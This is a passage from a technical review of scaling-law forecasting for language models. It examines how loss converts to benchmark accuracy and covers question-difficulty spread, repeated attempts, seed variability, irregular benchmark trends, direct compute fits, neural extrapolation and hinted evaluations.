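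This can make a benchmark's curve either steeper or flatter. If models stop choosing the misleading options on many questions at about the same stage, accuracy rises quickly while the loss on the correct answers hardly changes; accuracy rises more gradually if they stop at different stages. In the data from Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together with compute, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

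The researchers argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was competing with the correct answer, so there is no reason for gains and losses to balance. That is true, but the average can still follow a regular curve if the wrong options behave similarly in the ladder models and the target model. The MMLU curve from Bhagia and colleagues was accurate to within about 0.3 points when given the true task loss. The mechanism therefore explains why single questions are hard to predict better than it explains why whole benchmarks are.

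### Questions of similar difficulty

A benchmark's curve is the average of its questions' curves, so its steepness also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the accuracy on each question follows a sigmoid with steepness k_q, and question i has its midpoint at a loss of t_i. If all the midpoints are the same, the benchmark's curve is as steep as a single question's. If they are spread out, accuracy rises on different questions at different losses, so the average rises more slowly as loss falls.

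If the midpoints follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average is close to another sigmoid, with steepness

k ≈ k_q / √(1 + π × k_q² × s² / 8)

This uses a standard approximation for averaging a sigmoid over a normal distribution. The table shows its effect for questions with k_q = 40 per nat, an average midpoint of 2.0 nats, and an accuracy curve that runs from 0 to 100%.

| Spread of midpoints, s (nats) | Steepness of the benchmark, k | Amplification factor at the midpoint |
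|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.07 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

When the questions' midpoints are widely spread, the steepness of each question's own curve has little effect on k. Even if each question switched from always wrong to always right at its own exact loss, k could not exceed about 1.6/s, where s is the standard deviation of the midpoints. A benchmark with k = 20 must therefore have an s of at most about 0.08 nats, or 4% of a loss of 2.0.

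The same limit gives a rough idea of the spread in real benchmarks. For the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, the standard deviation could be at most 16% of the midpoint loss on HellaSwag and 64% on CommonsenseQA. The true values may be lower, because the curves for individual questions may also be gradual. These limits are consistent with HellaSwag having more uniform questions, but they don't prove it.

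*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) gives direct evidence that questions within one benchmark can differ a lot. The researchers had each model answer every question 100 times and recorded the pass rate. The questions differed so much in difficulty, and in how their pass rates changed with scale, that the researchers considered a single fitted function unsuitable and grouped similar questions together.

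Wu and Lo found a pattern that the formula doesn't cover, because the formula assumes that accuracy on every question rises as loss falls. They divided the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, models first got worse with scale and then improved. On the easiest, they improved, got worse, and then improved again. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where models started improving on the easiest questions again.

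A score can therefore stay flat while large changes offset each other, and it later climbs steeply because accuracy improves on several groups of questions at once. However, Wu and Lo grouped the questions using answers from the same small models whose trends they plotted. Some questions may have landed in the easy or hard group by chance, which could exaggerate the contrast between the groups.

### More attempts at each question

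The number of attempts a model gets is purely a scoring choice, so varying it cleanly tests whether scoring affects steepness. Under the pass@k metric, a model gets k attempts at each problem and passes if at least one is correct. This k is unrelated to steepness, so we write m for the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

| Success rate of one attempt | Pass rate with 1 attempt | Pass rate with 100 attempts |
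|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | almost 100% |

Allowing more attempts per problem moves the steep part of the curve towards weaker models and flattens it for strong models, which already pass nearly every time. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 1% barely changes accuracy when a model gets one attempt, but it adds more than 50 points when the model gets 100 attempts and only one has to succeed. Under the exact-match formula, the loss on a 100-token answer has to fall by only 0.023 nats per token to raise the success rate that much.

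In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how the pass rate on 128 GSM8K problems changed with compute for Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the negative logarithm of the pass rate as a power law in compute plus an irreducible term. The exponent rose from roughly 0.12–0.15 with one attempt per problem to about 0.3 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removed 24–29% of the reducible part of the negative logarithm with one attempt and about half with 10,000.

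The irreducible term was about 2 with one attempt and close to zero with 100 or more. A term of 2 implies that the pass rate would level off at exp(−2), or 14%, even with unlimited compute. This limit probably comes from fitting the law to weak models, since other models score far higher on GSM8K.

The researchers also fitted the pass rate to the likelihood of the reference solutions, a form of task loss, and that curve too became steeper as the number of attempts rose. They calculated all the pass rates from the same models' samples, so the difference in steepness can't come from the models. The experiment covers only one benchmark and one model family, but the arithmetic applies to any problem with repeated attempts.

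### Runs that differ only in their seed

The best evidence that some jumps come from the model itself is from training the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

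The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A developer who trains one model per size would probably see the jump and miss the gradual change. Depending on the random seeds, the same training recipe could produce a sudden jump or a smooth trend.

Exact-match scoring did not create the two groups. The runs still formed two groups when the researchers measured each answer by its highest loss on any single token, which is a continuous measure. They used the highest loss because one wrong token makes the whole sum wrong.

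They found the same split on MMLU, using an existing model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times. Then they continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions:

- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't give answers in the required format.
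- With 10%, one group still scored close to zero, and the other scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or above.

A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or above in every run with 10% MMLU questions. The smaller model's loss on the MMLU answers also split into two groups, but the training loss had a single, smooth peak. These runs only imitate full pretraining, and the split mainly separates runs that learned the answer format from runs that didn't, so it is weak evidence about whether knowledge of the subjects appears in the same way.

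Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar behaviour in fully pretrained models. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The probability of the correct token rose abruptly when a model learned the task, and this happened at very different points in training for different models.

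The researchers traced the change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer uses. They took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task and copied them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence of a real change inside the model. But each task was a single prompt, and the models were tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how well this applies to large benchmarks.

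If seeds split into two groups, even a perfect forecast of the general loss can't determine the accuracy. Suppose 60% of seeds lead to a score of 70% and the other 40% to a score of 25%, all with the same final loss. The average score is 52%, but no run scores near that. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) × 45, or 22 points, and a better loss forecast would not reduce it. A forecaster could at most give the two scores and the probability of each.

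How much this matters depends on how many separate skills a benchmark tests. If the score were the average of 100 equally important skills, each learned or missed independently with the same two outcomes, the standard deviation would fall from 22 points to 2.2. A split in the total score is much more likely when every question depends on one skill, such as giving answers in the right format. The probability of success changes with scale, so a developer would have to estimate it by training several seeds at each size of the ladder and then extrapolate it to the target.

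## How many benchmarks follow a fitted curve at all?

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 benchmarks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 of them (39%). The amplification factor applies to benchmarks like those 18, because it measures how much an error in loss changes the accuracy predicted by a known curve. On a benchmark without a reliable curve, a forecaster couldn't convert even an exact final loss to an accuracy.

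The 39% figure probably understates how many benchmarks follow some curve, since the other 28 include some with a noisy upward trend and some that follow a sigmoid. The figure also comes from fairly small models and from sorting plots by eye.

### Six kinds of scaling

The data came from Gadre and colleagues, who released their models' scores on 46 benchmarks. Their own claim was that they had predicted the average error over 17 benchmarks for two larger models from experiments that took 20 times less compute.

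Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for each benchmark and sorted the plots into six categories. The table paraphrases their definitions. Its scores are invented and assume a four-option test and five models whose losses fall from 3.2 to 2.0 nats in steps of 0.3.

| Category | Definition | Invented scores as loss falls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Accuracy rises with little variation around the trend | 26, 27, 31, 40, 62 |
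| Inverse | Accuracy falls as the loss improves | 34, 32, 29, 26, 22 |
| Nonmonotonic | Accuracy switches between rising and falling | 25, 31, 36, 30, 27 |
| Noisy | Accuracy rises but varies greatly around the trend | 26, 35, 29, 45, 41 |
| Trendless | Accuracy is flat, or too noisy to show a trend | 26, 24, 27, 25, 26 |
| Breakthrough | Accuracy is flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | 25, 25, 26, 61, 63 |

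The researchers put 18 of the 46 benchmarks in the predictable category and 28 in the other five. CommonsenseQA, for example, was nonmonotonic. The set includes popular tests such as HellaSwag and BoolQ, and the researchers stress that irregular scaling is easy to find among well-known benchmarks too.

They describe the predictable benchmarks as linear, which means that accuracy is a straight line once the loss has gone through a suitable transformation. In the first row of the table, the gain over chance is about 1, 2.5, 6, 15 and 37 points, so it multiplies by about 2.5 each time the loss falls by 0.3 nats. Plotted against the loss L, these scores form a curve, but plotted against exp(−3L) they form a straight line:

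Acc(L) = 0.25 + 148 × exp(−3L)

This is the formula from Gadre and colleagues with ε = 0.75, γ = 3 and a scale factor of 148. A forecaster who has found the line can extend it to a lower loss.

The other categories cause different problems. On a noisy benchmark, the forecast has a wide range, but its centre is still useful. On a trendless one, the best forecast is the average score so far, which holds until accuracy starts to move. Extending a steady inverse trend is risky, because on some tasks where larger models did worse, still larger ones did better again. Nonmonotonic benchmarks are the hardest, because the formula that fits one part of the data doesn't fit the next, and a forecaster can't tell whether the trend will reverse again.

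### Sorting the plots by eye

Lourie and colleagues did not set numerical criteria for their categories because they wanted conclusions that didn't depend on one formula. They also argued that researchers could disagree about formal criteria as easily as about individual plots. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, a critique of the first version of their paper, objects that it gave no threshold for how close a fit had to be, and that people differ in how much noise they tolerate. The published version added the definitions above and an R² for each benchmark, but no threshold.

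The objection is serious because a few judgements about how to classify benchmarks could change the headline result. Moving five benchmarks into the predictable category would raise its share from 39% to 50%. With only 46 benchmarks, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 26% to 54% even if they were a random sample of all benchmarks, which they are not. The results therefore show that irregular scaling is common, but not that most benchmarks scale irregularly.

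A cut-off on R² would make the sorting repeatable, but it would not sort benchmarks by how well one can forecast them. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the fitted curve accounts for, so it depends on how much accuracy varies across the models. Suppose the curves for two benchmarks have the same typical error, with scores scattering around each curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. R² is 0.99 if the values on the curve have a standard deviation of 10 points across the models, but 0.5 if that standard deviation is 1 point.

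The formula also limits which benchmarks can get a good R². The researchers searched only for curves on which accuracy rises as loss falls. For an inverse benchmark, the best such curve is a flat line with an R² of zero, even if accuracy declines steadily. The formula's curves also keep getting steeper as loss falls, so they fit poorly where accuracy levels off near a ceiling.

R² measures how closely the curve matches the models used to fit it, so even a high R² does not show that the curve can forecast the accuracy of a stronger model. The 39% is the share of benchmarks where existing models follow an orderly trend. The share on which a two-step forecast would succeed could be higher or lower.

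### Is a breakthrough irregular?

Accuracy that is flat, then rises, then levels off follows a sigmoid. Lourie and colleagues wrote in the July 2025 version of their paper that a sigmoid describes the breakthrough benchmarks better. They still count these benchmarks as irregular because a sigmoid is difficult to extrapolate.

Most two-step forecasts assume a sigmoid, and a breakthrough benchmark has that shape. Whether the forecaster can use it depends on which part of the curve the ladder covers. The table shows how the same benchmark would look to three developers with different ladders. The benchmark has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at 2.0 nats and a steepness of 20 per nat.

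| Losses in the ladder (nats) | Accuracy in the ladder | Category it would seem to belong to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 to 2.2 | 25% to 26% | Trendless |
| 2.2 to 2.05 | 26% to 45% | Predictable |
| 2.4 to 1.8 | 25% to 99% | Breakthrough |

The developer who sees a predictable benchmark could get a bad forecast. An exponential through the two ends of that developer's ladder stays within 1 point of the true accuracy between them. But when extended to a loss of 2.0 nats, it gives 75%, while the true accuracy is 62.5%. Just below 1.98 nats it reaches 100%, while the true accuracy is about 71%. The developer whose ladder covers the whole rise can estimate the midpoint and steepness from the data, even though the benchmark counts as irregular on that ladder.

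If a forecaster fits a sigmoid and the model ladder extends well into the rising part of the curve, the breakthrough benchmarks can be counted with the 18 predictable ones, and more than 39% of benchmarks are usable. But if the ladder ends on the flat part, as the smaller Delphi models did on GSM8K, breakthrough benchmarks are as hard to forecast as those with no trend.

### The same benchmark in two projects

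A benchmark's category can also depend on who runs the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared the results from Gadre and colleagues with those from DataDecide, which used several of the same training datasets and ten of the same benchmarks. To put both sets of results on one axis, Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on text from C4. The checkpoints came from models of five sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on five datasets and saved at eight points in training.

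Three of the ten benchmarks showed clearly different trends in the two projects:

- Accuracy on MMLU rose in both, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly.
- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the results from Gadre and colleagues and followed a clean curve in DataDecide's.
- BoolQ had a visible trend in the results from Gadre and colleagues and none in DataDecide's.

The projects used different model architectures and evaluation software. One program gives the model five worked examples before every question, while the other varies the number by benchmark. The programs also differ in their prompts and in whether they rank full answers or have the model pick a letter. Gadre and colleagues also used fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA, which raises the score a model gets by guessing. With so many differences, the comparison can't show which one made CommonsenseQA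 irregular.

An error in the evaluation can also create an irregular trend by itself. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments had wrong answers marked as correct for that benchmark. With such an answer key, a better model would choose the marked answers less often and score lower, so the plot would show inverse scaling even though the models were improving.

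A published curve may not apply to the same benchmark under another set-up. Lourie and colleagues advise each developer to check for a predictable trend in their own data, with plots and standard regression diagnostics, before relying on one.

### Narrow ranges of loss

According to Lourie and colleagues, the trend did not show on BoolQ with the DataDecide models because they covered too small a range of losses. The models from Gadre and colleagues covered a wider range.

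An invented example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points for each nat that loss falls, and scores vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the value that Bhagia and colleagues measured for BoolQ across late checkpoints. Suppose also that the models' losses are spread evenly over the range in the left column.

| Range of losses (nats) | Rise in accuracy over the range | R² of the trend |
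|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 40 points | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 4 points | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 0.08 |

Every row has the same underlying trend, but someone looking at the plots would probably call the first predictable, the second noisy and the last trendless.

A regression can detect a trend that isn't visible in a plot. With 200 independent measurements over a range of 0.2 nats, it would estimate a slope of 20 percentage points per nat with a standard error of about 2.3, clearly showing that accuracy rises as loss falls. The real standard error would be larger because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Still, the lack of a visible trend is weak evidence that there is none, particularly if the losses are close together.

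The same problem affects any ladder of similar models. Adding models between the existing ones would make the slope estimate more precise, but adding one much weaker or much stronger model usually helps more, as long as it is still on the part of the curve where accuracy changes.

### Small models and scores near chance

The models from Gadre and colleagues had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Models this small score at or near chance on many benchmarks, so their results look trendless or noisy even if larger models would show a clear trend. On a four-option test with 100 questions, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Scores for a group of such models could easily range from 17% to 33%, with no relation to their loss.

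Testing larger models would therefore change the 39%, either up or down. Some trendless benchmarks would become breakthroughs once models were good enough to score above chance, as Du and colleagues saw on MMLU. But accuracy on some of the 18 predictable benchmarks would level off near its ceiling, and the exponential formula would stop fitting them.

*(Mis)fitting scaling laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed published scaling laws. As Lourie and colleagues summarise it, the survey found that the laws are generally hard to reproduce and sensitive to the choice of formula, training set-up, data collection method and fitting algorithm. It also found that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

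Lourie and colleagues dispute that last finding in *Small-Scale Experiments* because their own small models followed a clear law once they were well tuned. But that law predicts only the loss. For benchmarks, they repeat the 39% figure and do not claim that better tuning would raise it.

Poor tuning may not add scatter around the loss-to-accuracy curve. It raises a model's loss and also lowers its benchmark accuracy. If accuracy falls by the amount the curve predicts for the higher loss, the badly tuned model stays on the curve, at a point with higher loss. Tuning would then matter a great deal for predicting loss and much less for converting loss to accuracy.

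Multiple-choice scoring may also cause some of the irregularity. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* found that it weakens the link between benchmark performance and scale. Krajewski and colleagues challenge the general view that predictions of accuracy are unreliable.

Lourie and colleagues claim only that scaling laws for benchmarks are unreliable under current practice. They compare the situation to the early years of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how to design and initialise them. They also note that the two projects they used may share biases that they missed.

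### Changing the text that measures the loss

Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between training sets. They took models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on either C4 or RedPajama, another public collection, and measured each model's loss on C4 text and on code in 100 programming languages. Then they compared models with equal loss by their accuracy on HellaSwag and on CoQA, a test in which the model answers questions in a conversation about a passage.

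| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both training sets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their benchmark scores are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the loss on the horizontal axis. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains source code and C4 has very little. Models trained on RedPajama are better at predicting code, which moves their points to a lower loss without changing their accuracy.

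Suppose one model trained on C4 and one trained on RedPajama both score 50% on HellaSwag, and both have a loss of 2.9 nats on C4 text. On code, the C4 model has a loss of 2.4 nats and the RedPajama model has a loss of 1.4 nats. Someone who compared the models by their loss on code would wrongly conclude that C4 is the better training set for HellaSwag, because the C4 model reached 50% at a much higher loss.

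This harms a forecast that uses a curve fitted to models trained on other data, because the shift between the two groups acts as an error in the midpoint. In the example, that shift is 1 nat. The forecast is not harmed when the ladder and the target share the same training data, since a change of validation text then moves all the points together.

It also means that a developer can't choose between data mixtures by comparing their losses or the curves fitted to them. Comparing the benchmark scores of small models, without extrapolating, may work better. Lourie and colleagues cite DataDecide, which found that this method picked the best data mixture at least as well as scaling laws did.

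### Models trained on the same data

Accuracy tracks loss much more closely when the training data stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that this relationship holds even between models with different hyperparameters, architectures or tokenizers.

They also checked this themselves with two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the layers that keep the network's internal values within a normal range. When they plotted accuracy against loss on several benchmarks, models of both versions followed the same trend. They had to pick benchmarks on which small models score above chance, such as ARC-Easy, so the check leaves out the kind of benchmark most likely to be irregular.

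Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, provide a somewhat harder test because they varied how the models used a fixed set of documents. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on parts of Dolma-3, a public collection of text. Some runs repeated the documents, sometimes more than 60 times. Others added paraphrases that a small language model had written in the style of a question, maths problem, FAQ or table.

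Accuracy still depended only on the loss. The researchers plotted mean accuracy over five benchmarks (HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, two reading comprehension tests and a test of predicting a passage's last word) against the loss on held-out Dolma-3 text. The runs with repeated documents and the runs with paraphrases fell on a single curve. This is encouraging for forecasters, since developers who run short of fresh text may have to use both repetition and paraphrasing.

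The evidence is weaker for hard benchmarks. The accuracy of such small models was close to random on GSM8K, HumanEval and TriviaQA (a set of general-knowledge questions). Qin and colleagues therefore measured bits-per-byte on the correct answers to these and similar benchmarks, and again found a single curve. But that curve relates one loss to another, and for the Delphi models on GSM8K, the step that failed was predicting accuracy from task loss.

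These results and the 39% can both be true. If models with equal loss have equal accuracy, accuracy is a function of loss, but that function can have any shape. In the invented nonmonotonic benchmark above, every model with a loss of 2.6 nats might score exactly 36%, and every model with a loss of 2.0 nats exactly 27%. All the models would then fall on one curve, but a forecaster who had seen only the part above 2.6 nats would predict that accuracy would keep rising as loss fell.

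Lourie and colleagues point out that a single curve is enough to compare two architectures trained on the same data. The architecture that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding accuracy with less compute, whatever that accuracy is. Forecasting the accuracy itself also requires knowing the shape of the curve at losses that no model in the ladder has reached.

### Averages and single benchmarks

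Gadre and colleagues use the words "scale reliably" in their paper's title, while Lourie and colleagues use "unreliable" in theirs, although both papers draw on the same models. Much of the disagreement arises because Gadre and colleagues forecast an average across benchmarks, and Lourie and colleagues later looked at single benchmarks.

An average is easier to predict because irregularities on different benchmarks partly cancel. If accuracy on each of 17 benchmarks varies independently around its trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average varies around its own trend with a standard deviation of 5/√17, or 1.2 points. With five benchmarks, as in the plot from Qin and colleagues, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. An average can therefore follow a smooth curve even if several of the benchmarks in it are noisy or nonmonotonic. Large changes can also leave the average unchanged,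 as when accuracy falls 10 points on one benchmark and rises 10 points on another.

A loss forecast that is too high lowers the predicted accuracy on every benchmark at once, so averaging across benchmarks does not cancel the error. The amplification factor for the average accuracy is the average of the benchmarks' factors. For the eight curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, the factors at the midpoints average 0.83, so if every task loss were 3% too high, the forecast average accuracy would be about 2.5 percentage points too low.

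## Which methods narrow the forecast, and at what cost?

Showing small models part of the solution gave the largest tested improvement, cutting the median forecast error on three hard benchmarks from 21 points to 4.3. Fitting accuracy directly to compute and training a neural network to extend accuracy curves also beat standard fits, by about 1.5 to 3 points. Each method needs something extra, such as a worked solution to every question, part of the target run, or a series of small models that already scores above chance.

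### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues drop the loss step and fit

−ln Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a test where guessing gives 25%, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20.

The formula gives an S-shaped rise. For GSM8K, the published constants imply an α of about 0.37, so −ln Q halves each time compute grows 6.4-fold. If it falls from 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, accuracy rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. (The published table of constants appears to list e^(−α) under A and ln A under α. Read that way, it reproduces the reported accuracies.)

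The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and maths. They fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, leaving out any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K (5.6 points).

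A more flexible formula with six constants allows the trend to change once. Its average error was slightly larger, at 2.5 points, but it was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. A forecaster would not know beforehand which formula to use for each benchmark.

The next table compares these direct fits with two-step fits to the same models. The two-step fits predict negative log-likelihood from compute, then convert it to accuracy with a straight line or a sigmoid.

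| Fit | Average error on larger models | Average R² on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, six constants | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two-step, straight line | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

The direct fits clearly did better, but the comparison is narrower than the paper suggests. Although the paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, the two direct rows match the published errors only for five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. If the two-step rows cover the same five, the comparison leaves out GSM8K and the programming tests.

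Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step errors to compounding, which is plausible, but they did not publish the error of each step separately. They also say that two-step fits often matched the ladder better than direct fits, but the table shows that direct fits matched it better on average. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from two-step curves that fitted poorly to begin with.

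### Does skipping the loss remove the amplification?

Skipping the loss moves the amplification to the compute axis, because the forecaster still has to estimate where accuracy climbs. Differentiating the formula gives the slope along that axis:

change in Q per unit of ln C = α × Q × (−ln Q)

The slope is greatest at Q = 37%, where it equals 0.37α. For GSM8K, that is about 9.5 points for each doubling of compute.

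Benchmarks that are steep in loss can stay hard to forecast even when the method predicts accuracy directly, without forecasting the loss. In the earlier example, a 3% error in the loss was equivalent to an error of roughly a factor of four in compute. If the direct curve for GSM8K is off by the same factor and predicts 37%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 19% to 55%. On ARC-Easy, where α is only 0.18, the same error at the steepest point would turn a forecast of 55% into a range of 49% to 62%.

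A direct fit also needs smaller models whose accuracy has already risen above the benchmark's floor, which is why it missed by 12 to 13 points on GSM8K with the Delphi models.

The tests also extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of the ladder, compared with about 190 times for the larger OLMo 2 model and 300 times for Delphi. A wrong ceiling might cause little error over so short a range. When Krajewski and colleagues let the ceiling vary, the error on PIQA fell from 1.5 to 0.2 points and on HellaSwag from 3.0 to 0.8. For WebQS, a set of factual questions, the same procedure cut the error from 1.7 points to 0.3 but gave a ceiling of 0.51, which the researchers consider unlikely to be correct. A forecast can evidently be accurate at 6.7 times the compute even if its curve will be wrong at larger scales.

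### One ratio of tokens to parameters

The direct law holds only for models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, because the same compute can be divided between parameters and tokens in very different ways. With 10^22 FLOPs, a developer could train a model with about 9.1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, or one with 3.2 billion parameters on 160 tokens per parameter.

To cover both cases, Krajewski and colleagues replaced compute with model size N and training tokens D:

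−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

With their constants for GSM8K, the larger of those two models would score about 45% and the smaller one 35%. Applying the curve for 20 tokens per parameter to the smaller model would therefore overestimate its score by about 10 points. The longer formula had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included every run with 160 tokens per parameter.

The data mixture has to stay the same too. For models trained on C4 instead, the two-constant law still fit eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and maths stayed at chance.

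In this study, the listed ladder runs with about 20 tokens per parameter and at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs add up to roughly 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly 90% of the compute of the largest held-out model. The OLMo 2 ladder used only 1% to 3% of its targets' compute. A developer may not need so many runs, since the direct fits stayed fairly accurate when the researchers moved the cut-off between ladder and targets. They also found that extrapolation is unreliable below a minimum amount of compute, which varies by benchmark and was higher for the two-step fits than for the direct ones. In the ICLR 2026 version, Krajewski and colleagues limit their claim to targets with up to 6.7 times the training budget.

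### Learning from other training runs

A forecaster can also use a neural network instead of choosing a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu to continue a model's accuracy curve, using the curves of earlier models as examples. This method addresses errors in the curve's shape and position.

The examples came from 144 DataDecide runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets. For each new run, the network takes two inputs:

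- The accuracies so far, with the amount of compute between each measurement and the next.
- The probabilities that the language model gives to about 256,000 words of held-out text, without averaging them into one loss.

The method returns five quantiles of the accuracy at a chosen later point. The middle one is the forecast, and the outer two mark a range that should contain 80% of the outcomes.

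Hu and colleagues gave the network the first 20% of each new run and had it predict the rest. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids that map loss to accuracy. MMLU's 57 subjects count as separate tasks, but the network also does better on the other nine benchmarks, where its error averages 1.8 points and the sigmoids' averages 3.6.

The sigmoids received the true loss at every later checkpoint, so their error of 3.56 points came entirely from the conversion to accuracy. They did little better than a forecaster who always predicted each task's average score in the training data, who would have missed by about 4.1 points. The sigmoids did worst on models unlike those in the training data. On the older Pythia models and a hybrid architecture, their error was about four times as large as on DataDecide runs with a new seed.

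Hu and colleagues call the true loss a strict advantage for the sigmoids, but the network also had an advantage because it was given the new run's early scores. A version of the network given only those scores, without the loss or probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement. A developer could therefore first try the much simpler remedy of shifting an existing sigmoid until it passes through those early scores. The published comparison does not include that baseline.

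The network's uncertainty ranges were nearly the right width on average, since those meant to contain 80% of the true accuracies contained 77.6%. Coverage could still differ greatly between tasks. If the ranges contained 95% of the true accuracies on half the tasks and 60% on the other half, the overall figure would still be about 78%.

The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids. It worked on 13 tasks left out of its training, which is not possible with a separate sigmoid for each task.

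The network runs in seconds on a laptop, and the training data is public. The main drawback is that the developer must first complete a fifth of the target run. The tests covered only classification tasks, in which the model picks an answer from a list. They are weak evidence about GSM8K or HumanEval, where accuracy may stay near zero throughout the first fifth of a run, leaving the network no trend to extrapolate.

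### Making the test easier for small models

When every model in a ladder scores near zero, *Hinted Scaling Laws* proposes creating a trend by giving the models varying amounts of help. A higher hint level H means more help, and H = 0 is the original test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested three kinds of hint. Suppose a problem's worked solution is "Each box holds six eggs, so multiply six by four."

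- **Truncation** shows the first part of the solution. At H = 0.5, the model sees "Each box holds six eggs" and has to continue.
- **Masking** hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.5, the model might see "Each ___ holds ___ eggs, ___ multiply ___ by ___."
- **Logit mixing** uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. This method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

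For example, suppose the tested model gives a wrong token a logit of 2 and the right token a logit of 0, while the teacher gives them 0 and 3. If these are the only candidates, the right token has a probability of 12% without the teacher, 38% at H = 0.5, and 73% at H = 1.

With each kind of hint, accuracy rose smoothly as the hint level increased, and larger models mostly stayed ahead of smaller ones. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to all the scores:

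Acc = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β1 × log10 C + β2 × H + β3))

σ is the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A and B are its upper and lower limits, and F is the lowest possible accuracy. Inside the sigmoid, help and scale are interchangeable, since one unit of H has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β2/β1). For the released chat models, C is the number of parameters instead of compute.

This example uses an invented benchmark with a floor of zero, a ceiling of 100%, β1 = 2, β2 = 6 and β3 = −48.

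| Compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10^21 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10^23 (target) | 12% | 73% | 98% |

On a test with 256 questions, the two small models would often both score zero without hints. With full hints, their scores of 12% and 50% show how much a tenfold increase in compute helps. The difference between scores at H = 0.5 and H = 1 shows how much the hints help. The forecaster adds the effect of another hundredfold increase in compute and subtracts the effect of the hints to forecast 12% for the target.

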